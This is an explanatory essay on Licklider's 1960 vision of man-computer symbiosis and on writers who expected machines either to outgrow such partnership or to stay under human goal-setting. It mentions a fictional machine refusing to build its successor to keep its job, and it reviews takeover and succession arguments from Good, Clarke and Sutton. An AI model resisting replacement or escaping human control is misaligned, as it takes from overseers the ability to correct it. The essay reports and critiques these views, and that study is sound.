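# The early expectation that machines would outgrow human-machine symbiosis, and what it means for lasting partnership with AI

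## Licklider's 1960 essay and the end it foresaw for partnership

Man-computer symbiosis is close cooperation in which a person and a computer work on the same problem, each doing the part of the thinking that it does better. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider introduced the term in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), when most users handed punched cards to an operator and came back hours or days later for the result. The essay helped set the direction of interactive computing, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still cite it as the origin of the idea that people and intelligent machines can be partners. Near the beginning, Licklider also wrote that the partnership was probably not the final arrangement and that machines might eventually do most thinking by themselves, but not all of these writers mention that passage.

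Licklider wrote in the years of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system steers towards a goal by measuring how far away it is and acting to close the gap. A thermostat works this way, and so does a hand reaching for a glass. Because feedback describes both nerves and circuits, it raised the question of how much of a brain's work a machine could do. Several writers of the period expected machines to surpass people, but they disagreed about what would follow. The statistician I. J. Good and the writer Arthur C. Clarke thought that machines would go on alone, while Wiener and the engineer Douglas Engelbart reserved goal-setting for people.

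The disagreement bears on current research into alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or ought to want. Much of that research treats alignment as a property that developers train into a system and then test. Relational alignment is a family of proposals that instead treat it as a quality of an ongoing relationship in which both people and AI adapt. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, describes a version called bidirectional alignment. A person keeps revising how they teach the model until it fits their goals and values, and the system's outputs and explanations in turn change how the person makes decisions. Any such proposal depends on the relationship lasting. If Licklider was right that human-machine partnership would be temporary, the arrangement that keeps machines aligned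 would end when the machines had become most capable.

### Licklider and the essay

Licklider (1915–1990) had studied hearing and speech before he turned to computers, and he wrote the essay while working at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. His colleague Robert Taylor recalls, in the preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990), that Licklider's group there bought the first PDP-1, an early interactive computer, and built on it one of the first time-sharing systems, which let several people use one machine at once. In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Defense Department, asked him to create and run a programme to fund computer research. By Taylor's account, its budget exceeded the combined spending of all other government-supported agencies on the subject. Most manufacturers and directors of computer centres argued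 that time-sharing wasted machine time, but Licklider persisted. The programme led to commercial time-sharing in the late 1960s and to networking in the following decade, and it supplied the research base for the first American doctoral programmes in computer science. Taylor was writing a memorial to a friend and may have been generous, but the outline is not in dispute. The essay owes part of its standing to this later career, when Licklider had the money to build much of what he had described.

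The essay takes up eight pages of the March 1960 issue of a journal on human factors in electronics. Some encyclopedia entries wrongly date it to August 1962, but according to a note on the first page, the manuscript arrived on 13 January 1960 and the revised version on 18 January. In the same note, Licklider credits the Air Force Office of Scientific Research with most of the funding for the background work. The only calendar date he gives for the end of the partnership also comes from an Air Force study.

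### What he meant by symbiosis

Licklider opens with the fig tree. Only one species of insect pollinates it, and that insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. He takes his definition of symbiosis from Webster's dictionary, which describes it as a living together "in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms". That definition requires only closeness and difference, but the fig tree and the insect also benefit from and depend on each other. (Biologists call a symbiosis that benefits both species mutualism.) Licklider says that no such partnership between people and computers existed in 1960, but he hoped for one within "not too many years".

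Licklider distinguishes symbiosis from two existing arrangements that resembled it. The first is what J. D. North, of the British aircraft maker Boulton Paul, had called "mechanically extended man" in 1954. In such a system the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machinery extends an arm or an eye, so there is only one organism. The second arrangement, produced by automation, was nearly the reverse. In large computer-centred systems for information and control, the operators mainly did jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate, so they were "there more to help than to be helped". Licklider says these systems are not symbiotic. He calls them semi-automatic, meaning that they "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal".

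That denial is in tension with his next paragraph, where he allows that machines may come to outdo the brain in most of its functions. In a semi-automatic system a person does a job because no machine can do it yet, whereas in a symbiosis the person does it because people do it well. Which description applies depends on how good the machines are at the time. If they keep improving, the person is gradually left with only the jobs that nobody has managed to automate, and the symbiosis turns into the semi-automatic system that Licklider wanted to distinguish from it. He does not draw this inference himself, but it follows fairly directly from the two paragraphs.

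Licklider wanted the partnership for two kinds of work that the computers of his day did badly: formulating problems and thinking under time pressure. A computer in 1960 stopped when it reached an alternative the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider wanted a machine that would take part in trial and error and expose flaws in a person's reasoning while that person was still working out what to ask. To illustrate time pressure, he describes a commander who formulates a battle problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is over before the commander receives the result, twenty feet of paper covered in numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation.

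### Eighty-five per cent, and who does what

Licklider's empirical support for the proposal was a small study of himself. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work and found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to work. Keeping the records soon took up most of his time, and he settled for less detail than he had planned. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. For example, he once had to compare six experiments relating the intelligibility of speech to the level of background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the data comparable and then needed only a few seconds to find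 out what he wanted to know. He was also embarrassed to notice that he had chosen which questions to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider admits that this evidence is thin. He was both the observer and the only subject, and he hoped that his own pattern was untypical but feared that it was not. Even taken at face value, the figure shows at most that a machine able to search, calculate and plot would save a researcher most of those hours. The log doesn't show whether a machine could also do the work done in the other 15 per cent, so Licklider needs another argument for the view that people should keep that part.

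Licklider bases the partnership on a comparison of abilities. People, he writes, are "noisy, narrow-band devices", but their nervous systems have many channels active in parallel, and they can reprogram themselves as new information comes in. Computers are very fast and accurate, but they perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and stay within their programming. People speak redundant languages built around whole objects and actions, while computers use two symbols and have no appreciation of objects. Each can therefore supply what the other lacks. He calls these differences "genotypic", as if they were inherent in people and computers. Yet in the same passage he warns that general statements about computers are hazardous, because their capabilities are increasing almost daily. The weaknesses he lists for computers were those of the machines of 1960, so the division of labour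 he based on them had a limited life from the start.

Under that division, people formulate the hypotheses, ask the questions, think of mechanisms and models, define the criteria and judge the computer's output. They also handle very improbable situations, which Licklider considers an important function because the sum of their probabilities can be "much too large to neglect". When the computer has no applicable routine, people fill the gap. The computer turns hypotheses into testable models, tests the models against data, runs simulations, draws graphs and does the clerical work between decisions. When there is enough basis for formal analysis, it can use statistics, decision theory or game theory to make elementary evaluations of a course of action. It also helps with diagnosis, pattern matching and recognising relevance where it usefully can, but with "a clearly secondary status".

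In the essay's opening Summary, Licklider states without reservation that people will set the goals, but in the body he writes that they will do so "of course, at least in the early years". That sentence belongs to a section on how the partners will share the work, so the early years must be those of the partnership. On the plainest reading, then, he allowed that machines might begin to supply goals while the partnership still lasted.

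Licklider never explains the remark. He comes closest in a later discussion of programming, where he says that people instruct a computer by specifying steps and instruct one another by specifying goals. Nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed itinerary. Paraphrasing Wiener, Licklider says that such travellers keep trying to decrease the amount by which they "are not yet in the smog". This is feedback in the cybernetic sense, and he expected that computers too would eventually devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals. Someone would still have to state those goals, however, and Licklider gives only six words to the further step of a machine choosing the goal.

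### The caveat and its dates

Licklider writes in the introduction that symbiosis is "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thinks it "entirely possible" that electronic or chemical machines will eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people then regarded as exclusively its own. His evidence is the AI research of the 1950s. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 computer proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. Other programs rivalled people in restricted areas such as chess and pattern recognition, and the "general problem solver" of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw might remove some of the restrictions. Licklider concludes that it is worthwhile to avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding that machines alone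 will dominate "cerebration", or thinking, in the distant future.

Licklider is more certain of the partnership than of its end. He thinks it probable that symbiosis is not final, and possible that machines will outdo the brain, though only in most functions. But he says plainly that there "will nevertheless be a fairly long interim" in which people and computers, working together, make the main intellectual advances.

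Licklider bases his estimate of how long the partnership would last on the work of a study group on the Air Force's future research and development, which had predicted that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much "thinking or problem solving of military significance". That leaves twenty years from 1960, which he divides into about five for developing symbiosis and fifteen for using it. But he adds that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", so the partnership, counting from 1965, would end somewhere between 1975 and 2465. The range extends five years below his estimate and 485 above it, which suggests that he put little weight on the study group's date.

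The study group's milestone also differs from the point at which machines would outgrow the partnership. Machines could solve many military problems by themselves and still fall well short of outdoing the brain in most of its functions. People and computers might then go on making the main advances together for some time after the milestone had passed.

The length of the interim hardly mattered for Licklider's purposes. It only had to be long enough to justify five years of development, and he expected those years to be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind". This is a good argument for building a partnership, but it gives no reason to prolong one. Licklider does not discuss what people would do afterwards, whether the machines would still serve human ends, or whether anyone should try to postpone the change. He also does not return to the fig tree and its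 insect, whose relationship is a poor model for what he was now predicting. The tree and the insect continue to need each other, whereas after the interim the computer would no longer need a person's help to think, however much people still needed the computer.

### Forecast or concession

Licklider says he conceded the distant future to machines to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, so he may not have meant the concession entirely seriously. Those enthusiasts could have dismissed his proposal as a stopgap until thinking machines arrived. Conceding the point secured the near future for his project without weakening his argument, which depended only on the interim. It may also have helped that he cited a study of the Air Force's own problems that put such machines some twenty years away, since the Air Force was paying for his work.

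The tactical reading doesn't explain enough of the essay, though. Licklider says that symbiosis is probably not final before he mentions avoiding argument, and 14 of the 27 works in his reference list support the point by documenting what AI programs could already do. He also counts himself among the enthusiasts by putting "other" in brackets before the word. The time limit on goal-setting is the hardest part to explain as a tactic, because it appears three sections later, in a plain description of who does what, where he had no opponent to placate.

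Licklider probably believed his forecast that machines would outgrow the partnership, and also found it convenient. He seems to have had no firm opinion about when it would come true. Because he probably believed it, readers who want to claim him as the ancestor of a permanent partnership can't dismiss the forecast as a mere courtesy to rivals.

In April 1968 Licklider and Taylor published *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which does not repeat the 1960 essay's expectation that the partnership would end. Digital Equipment Corporation later reprinted the two together. The 1968 paper is about people working with one another through computers. Licklider and Taylor describe a project meeting, organised by Engelbart, where shared television monitors displayed each speaker's outline and files. They report that the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. They also imagine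 a personal program called OLIVER that would take notes on what its owner did, read and bought, keep a record of the owner's "value structure", and develop idiosyncrasies as it learned to serve that one person. They write that future programs will be "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive". Near the end they suggest, evidently as a joke, that unemployment will vanish for ever because adapting the network's software to each new generation of computers will occupy the whole world's population.

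Licklider and his co-author never suggest in the article that the human part might end, but it would be rash to infer that Licklider had changed his mind. They were writing for a magazine, they estimated costs only six years ahead, and the distant future of thinking had little to do with communication among people. Programs that supplement their users are also what he had predicted for the interim. The article does show that he could recommend partnership at length without feeling he had to add that it would end.

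### How later readers kept or dropped it

Thierry Bardini included the caveat in *Bootstrapping* (2000), a history of Engelbart's work, and expanded it. According to Bardini, Licklider foresaw a time when machine thinking would surpass human direction and become independent of it, as a basic stage in human evolution. Independence is a reasonable reading of "machines alone". The evolutionary claim is harder to find in the essay, which contains little biology beyond the fig tree example.

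In *Licklider 1960*, a set of retrospective notes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) takes Licklider to argue that the period of "intelligence augmentation" may be "transient on the path to full automation", but long enough to be worth thinking through. Karpathy finds the Air Force estimate comical and remarks that "20 years away" seems to be code for having no idea. He also notes that the programs Licklider cited as signs of progress relied on knowledge that people had encoded by hand as rules of logic, and that they turned out to be false starts. But he would tell Licklider that he had been on the right track on the main point, because augmentation did last a long time. Writing at the end of 2023, Karpathy judged that computers had begun to make progress on general thinking only in about the past year, through statistical methods for which Licklider had neither the hardware nor the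 data.

These corrections weaken the caveat less than one might expect. The study group's forecast was refuted when 1980 passed, but Licklider allowed for anything between 10 and 500 years, and that range has not been refuted. The false starts are more serious, because he expected machines to surpass people by extrapolating from particular programs, and those programs led to little. If machines do outgrow the partnership by another route, he will have been right about the outcome for largely wrong reasons. His shorter forecasts give no reason to trust his dates either. He thought practically significant speech recognition might be five years away, and Karpathy puts the actual wait at 62.

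Tong's review leaves out the caveat. It traces modern human-AI collaboration to the 1960 essay, describes Licklider's vision as one of "deep, co-equal partnership", and contrasts it with Engelbart's, in which the computer is a tool under human control. Parts of the essay support a collegial reading. Licklider wants people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and he likens the machine to another engineer. He also describes a little mutual adaptation, praising programmers for adopting notations that translate readily into machine language and expecting an operator to learn to print in a way the machine can read. These passages are a reasonable place to start looking for a precursor to relational alignment.

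"Co-equal" does not fit Licklider's account. In his division of labour, people make the "leading" contributions and the computer is secondary wherever the work resembles judgement. After the interim, the machines dominate. The two sides could be equal only briefly, somewhere between those states, and he does not describe such a moment. Tong may have made the error by relying on the essay's Summary, since the review gives the human tasks as they appear there, and both the caveat and the limit on goal-setting occur only in the body. The omission affects what Tong recommends. The review ends by calling for research on long-term co-adaptation between people and AI, as the way to durable gains and to the close coupling that Licklider envisioned. Licklider expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances through that coupling for a fairly long time, but he did not expect it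 to last.

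## The view that machines would go on alone

Licklider conceded in a single clause that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he supported this with little more than a list of programs. Other writers argued the point at length. Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), I. J. Good added the argument that a good enough machine would design a better one, which he developed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Arthur C. Clarke presented that argument to Playboy readers in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). All four expected machines to surpass people,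 but they had different reasons and felt differently about the prospect.

| Writer | What drives the overtaking | When | What people do afterwards | Is it welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines develop far faster than living things | "In the course of ages" | Tend the machines, as their domestic animals | He predicts kind treatment, then urges people to destroy every machine |
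| Turing, 1951 | Machines do not die and can sharpen their wits on one another | Soon after they begin to think | Try to understand what the machines are saying | He doesn't say |
| Good, 1959 | Machines design better machines | Roughly 1972 to 1989 | Stop working | Only if the machines aim to serve people |
| Good, 1965 | The same | Probably before 2001 | Stop inventing, and perhaps become redundant | Yes, if the machine is docile |
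| Clarke, 1968 | The same | Well before the late 21st century | Live without jobs, in small numbers | Mostly yes |

### Machines as the next species

Butler wrote four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and he treats machinery as a new kingdom of life beside the animals and plants. His evidence is that machinery had advanced quickly, from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the giant steamship of the day, while living things had advanced slowly. He thinks usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does in nature, since people copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest. His example of a vestigial organ is the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had shrunk from a flat base that kept the heat off the table. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which is close to what cybernetics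 would later call feedback, and Butler expects it to do for machines what intellect had done for the human race.

Butler says people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He finds this reassuring at first, because people treat their animals kindly and machines would have reason to do the same. They would need people to feed them, repair them and above all help them reproduce. But this need would last only until machines could reproduce unaided. Butler considers that day remote, though he points out that machinery already helps to make machinery and that people would like nothing better than for it to do more. People pursuing their own interest therefore gradually remove the need that protects them.

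It's hard to say how much of this Butler meant. He claims in the same passage that meat-eating has made animals happier on balance, which reads as a joke, and he ends by calling for "war to the death" against machines. He adds that if people can't destroy the machines, human servitude has already begun. In *Erewhon* (1872), the satirical novel that grew out of the letter, a scholar's treatise has persuaded a whole country to scrap every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The scholar fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that exists, and that fear makes sense even if Butler meant the remedy ironically.

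John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College and a pioneer of computing, later predicted a permanent union from the same dependence. According to Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he expected people to provide computers with electricity and spare parts and to reproduce them, so that neither species could survive without the other. Butler had already described the development that would end such a union.

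Evolution also gives less reason to expect machines to replace people than Butler's letter suggests. Some of its largest steps were mergers, in which smaller entities joined into a larger whole and divided the labour among themselves. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* reviews these steps and credits the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin with a similar theory in the 1970s, which emphasised how well symbiotic aggregates can predict their surroundings. The faster development of machines therefore shows that they will change more than people do, but not whether they will replace people or combine with them.

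### Greater speed

Without relying on a theory of evolution, Turing said in his lecture that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. At some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He told intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. This is not very comforting, because people would be students of the machines and no longer contributors.

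Good expected the pulses in a computer to run perhaps a million times as fast as those in a brain. At that rate, a machine that thought exactly as a person does would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and a human colleague could hardly take part without making it wait.

However, greater speed lets a machine outpace people only at the kinds of thinking it can already do. The computers of 1960 were far faster than their users at arithmetic but could not pose a research question. Good also saw that the brain makes up for its slow parts by using many at once. He put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion and concluded that a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to compete.

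### Machines that design machines

The argument that later writers repeat most often is Good's. He had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, and he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In steps, his argument of 1965 runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
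3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than people at designing machines, and could design one better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people will therefore never have to invent anything again, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

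Good defended the opening premise partly on cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people could make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He didn't explain the factor of two, and his argument didn't depend on it. He was optimistic mainly because he thought a large artificial neural network could learn from experience, through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

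This also gave him an answer to the most common objection of the time. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Gilbert Burck (1964) wrote that a researcher had to instruct a machine painstakingly in how to be original, so its performance rested on the intelligence of its "preceptor". That fairly described programs written by hand. But in 1959 Good had already defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. He called it "learning of type II" when a system also improves how it makes those modifications. A machine that learns in either way can gain abilities its instructor never had.

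The step from the first ultraintelligent machine to an explosion is less secure. If people could build such a machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it at least a little. It doesn't follow that the improvements will keep coming at the same rate. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. Capability then nearly doubles every seven generations, without limit. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky frames this as a question of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and he presents it as an open problem. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises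 don't support that certainty.

I. J. Good considers whether the machine would cooperate. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That removes its motive for refusing, but it also leaves people with one machine that nobody can replace.

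Good's two papers differ on what would make the explosion safe. In 1959 he wrote that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. People would choose that aim beforehand. By 1965 he was relying on the machine to explain how to control it. This is close to circular, since people would have to trust the machine's advice before they could check it. James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out that condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

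The paper is hopeful overall, but uneasy. Good values the machine at a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, which someone had put at £100,000 million, but adds that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative. He also accepts that the human race may become redundant. He seems to have lost his hope later. His longtime assistant told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and in a 1998 autobiographical note Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the paper should read "extinction".

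### Symbiosis as the stage before

Good used Licklider's word for the period before the explosion. Until people built an ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, perhaps the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working in a very close relationship, "sometimes called 'symbiotic'", although he would have preferred "biomechanical". He expected the results to be impressive enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work. Good therefore expected the partnership to still be under way in 1980, the year Licklider, following the Air Force group, had given as roughly its end.

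Good's example is chess, where the machine contributes speed and accuracy and the person contributes imagination. But he adds that much of this imagination can be reduced to routine, since moves that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. He thought the same was true of other kinds of thinking. On this view, people can hand over to machines whatever they can explain, so the human share of the work shrinks as people come to understand it. Licklider had more or less taken the differences between people and computers as given, at least for the interim. Good's account explains why work would keep passing from people to machines.

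In the 1959 paper he had used "symbiosis" to mean the union of a general-purpose computer with a partly random network inside one artificial intelligence. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the network would do the rest. The division of labour resembles Licklider's, but both partners are machines.

Unlike Licklider's essay, the same paper gives a reason to prolong the interim. Good believed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was nearly good enough to set off the explosion, so people would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people "a chance to adapt". He was thinking of adaptation, not partnership, but a longer transition would also give people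 more time to settle the terms of a relationship with machines before the machines outgrow it.

### Which argument the caveat needs

Speed, self-improvement and evolutionary succession are separate arguments, although Clarke and many later writers move from one to another within a page. Licklider's caveat does not fully depend on any of them. He proposed a partnership even though he accepted that computers were faster than people, so speed alone cannot end it. Human engineers could make every improvement he foresaw, without any machine designing its successor. He also conceded dominance only in "cerebration", and a machine could do nearly all the world's thinking without being humanity's evolutionary successor.

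His argument does assume that machines will become capable of more kinds of thinking and continue to improve past the human level. Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied that premise in a passage that Clarke quotes. Minsky thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop", or to suppose that people could always compete with them in wit and wisdom. He was making only the modest claim that human ability is not a natural limit, and anyone who thinks it is has the burden of proof.

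The caveat does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Even if improvements get harder, as critics of that idea argue, slow progress by people would still end the interim, only later. But the caveat by itself does not support predictions that machines will take control. Minsky left that open in the same passage, where he wondered whether people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to".

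### Living beside the machines

Clarke accepted Good's argument and asked what life would be like afterwards. He expected each generation of computers to last perhaps only a few months once machines could improve themselves. Good had written that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped keep the other animals at bay, to which Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals.

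Clarke thought the abilities of even superior people would become as hard to sell as their muscle power, well before the late 21st century. Gardeners, handymen and construction workers would keep their jobs longest, because their work takes dexterity and adaptability more than intelligence. Society would have to organise itself around "full unemployment", and the great problem would be boredom. His remedy was to educate everyone to the level of the average college graduate within 50 years. He also expected the population to fall a long way, perhaps to a million people living as nomads in a world that had mostly gone back to wilderness. The machines would live in the deep sea or in orbit. People would have access to the machines' knowledge, and although they would no longer make discoveries, they could try to understand and enjoy them.

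Clarke sees no reason why this coexistence should not be stable, "at least for many centuries". His model is the Amish of Pennsylvania, who have rejected much of the technology around them and prosper inside a larger society that they do not try to join. The comparison shows that a small group can live well beside a more powerful culture without understanding it. But American law protects the Amish, and their neighbours are human beings who share most of their needs and many of their values. Clarke says there will be "no areas of conflict" with machines, but gives no reason to expect the same restraint from them. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines, though he hopes it won't happen, the machines treating any population above a million as an epidemic and ordering euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150.

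Clarke expects human and machine societies to interact "continuously but lightly" for a time. In the long run, he expects the machines to turn to goals that people cannot comprehend, and thinks they may leave for other parts of the galaxy. He had considered a synthesis of man and machine in 1962, but in this essay the two live as neighbours and no longer work together. A proposal to keep machines aligned through close and constant contact with people would be hard to apply in such a world, because they would have only light contact.

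### The record of the dates

The most familiar objection to this view is that the dates were wrong. The Air Force group's date of 1980 passed without machines that could do much military thinking alone. Good first forecast "a really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives about 1972 to 1989 counting from the December 1958 lecture on which he based the paper. Since he thought a useful machine would already be close to the explosion, this forecast in effect dated the explosion too. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this sentence in *Technological Singularity* and gave his own range for superhuman intelligence as 2005 to 2030.

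A missed date does not refute the underlying prediction, and Good, like Licklider, qualified his forecast. His first forecast assumed that people would succeed within a century, which he thought only "odds on". This defence is a little too easy, though, because it can be repeated after every missed date. The failures do show that these writers could not judge how much work remained, so their confidence about timing deserves no weight.

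Good predicted the methods of AI much better than Licklider did. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network running in parallel, to learn partly by reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language very well. Apart from his suggestion that miniature radio sets might connect the neurons, this roughly describes the leading AI systems of 2026, though he badly underestimated how long they would take to develop.

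Current forecasters place the event about as far ahead as the Air Force group did. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May on when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. The answer is again a little over twenty years away, but the milestone is far more demanding than the Air Force group's, and the panel could judge the remaining distance from systems that already did a good deal of professional work. AI has also advanced quickly since the spring, so the dates may prove too late. If Licklider's interim began in 1965, as he had planned, even 2050 would make it 85 years long, well within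 his range.

### Those who accept succession

Some researchers now regard succession as something to prepare for and perhaps be glad of. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to embrace the change instead of resisting it. He gave his reasons more fully in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single authority or agreed view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is more or less inevitable, whether the successors are AI systems or people augmented by AI.

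The last of these premises is the weakest. Intelligence helps in gaining power, but the most powerful people are not generally the most intelligent, and institutions often remain under the control of people who know less than their advisers. The lack of a single human authority is a better reason for pessimism about control, because no one can decide for everyone to stop. Sutton's inclusion of augmented people also softens the conclusion, since a future in which people have changed is not one in which machines have gone on alone.

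Even if he is right about what will happen, that doesn't settle whether to welcome it. Sutton suggests that people might think of AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive and outdo them, but they also expect the children to care about some of the same things, and they don't expect to make way for them all at once. The writer Daniel Faggella would hand the future only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly put it in charge instead of humanity. Someone would have to judge whether it was worthy before the handover, while people could still refuse.

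## The view that people would always set the goals

Good, Clarke and Sutton expected people to give up the lead to machines eventually. Many others have expected people to go on choosing the purpose of the work and judging the result, even if machines do more and more of it. Douglas Engelbart assumed this when he planned a research programme in 1962. Norbert Wiener thought people would get what they wanted from machines only if they took great care, and the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel thought a machine could have no purposes except those of its programmer. Their reasons are largely independent, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

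### A system with no end date

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a plan for improving people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He wrote it for the Air Force office that had also paid for most of Licklider's background research. He observed that people already extend their natural abilities through artifacts such as tools and machines, the language they use to divide the world into concepts, the methods they follow, and training in all of these. He treated a trained person and these aids as one system, and he expected an improvement in any part to lead to improvements in the others. A computer display, for instance, does little for someone who still uses methods suited to paper.

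Engelbart's example is an architect working at a screen three feet across, with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect tries out layouts on a steep site, moves the whole structure about five feet, and adjusts its shape until it suits the hillside. The clerk draws the views he asks for, keeps his lists and does the calculations. When he checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers, the clerk works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The clerk doesn't decide whether glare matters or what the building is for.

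Engelbart sets no date for the end of this arrangement. In his introduction he expects improvements to continue until all the dozens of disciplines that contribute to them have come to a standstill, and he doesn't suggest that the computer might stop needing the architect before then. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added ability to pursue the next ones, which is why he wanted to begin with a system that helped people write computer programs. As with Good's machines that design better machines, each improvement helps produce the next, but a person remains part of whatever improves. Sixty years later, the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* still described the work as having barely begun.

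Engelbart thought it unlikely that people's intelligence was what limited their effectiveness, so better aids would keep helping. He may well have been right about 1962. But if the clerk learned to design buildings better than the architect, the system as a whole would still improve. By Engelbart's measure this would be progress, even if the architect now only described what the client wanted. Engelbart gives no argument that people will keep even that role. It follows from his definition of augmentation, in which the system serves the person's needs.

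### Wiener's warning

Wiener saw more danger in the same arrangement. He gave a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, seventeen days before Licklider's manuscript reached its journal, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). It began with an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People inferred that a machine must always remain open to human interference, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Wiener rejected the opinion entirely. He argued that machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations and could be dangerous as a result.

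Wiener's evidence was checkers. The simplest program scores each legal move by adding up weighted factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. It plays rigidly, and an opponent can learn to trick it. A learning program periodically reviews past games to find the weights that best fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. He concluded that such machines "most definitely" escape their makers' completely effective control.

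That conclusion sounds more alarming than the evidence warrants. A programmer who loses to his machine at checkers can still turn it off, and the machine is still pursuing the goal he set. But he can no longer explain why it makes a particular move or predict the next one. Wiener's argument depends only on this loss, because he goes on to ask what happens when a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow is also very fast.

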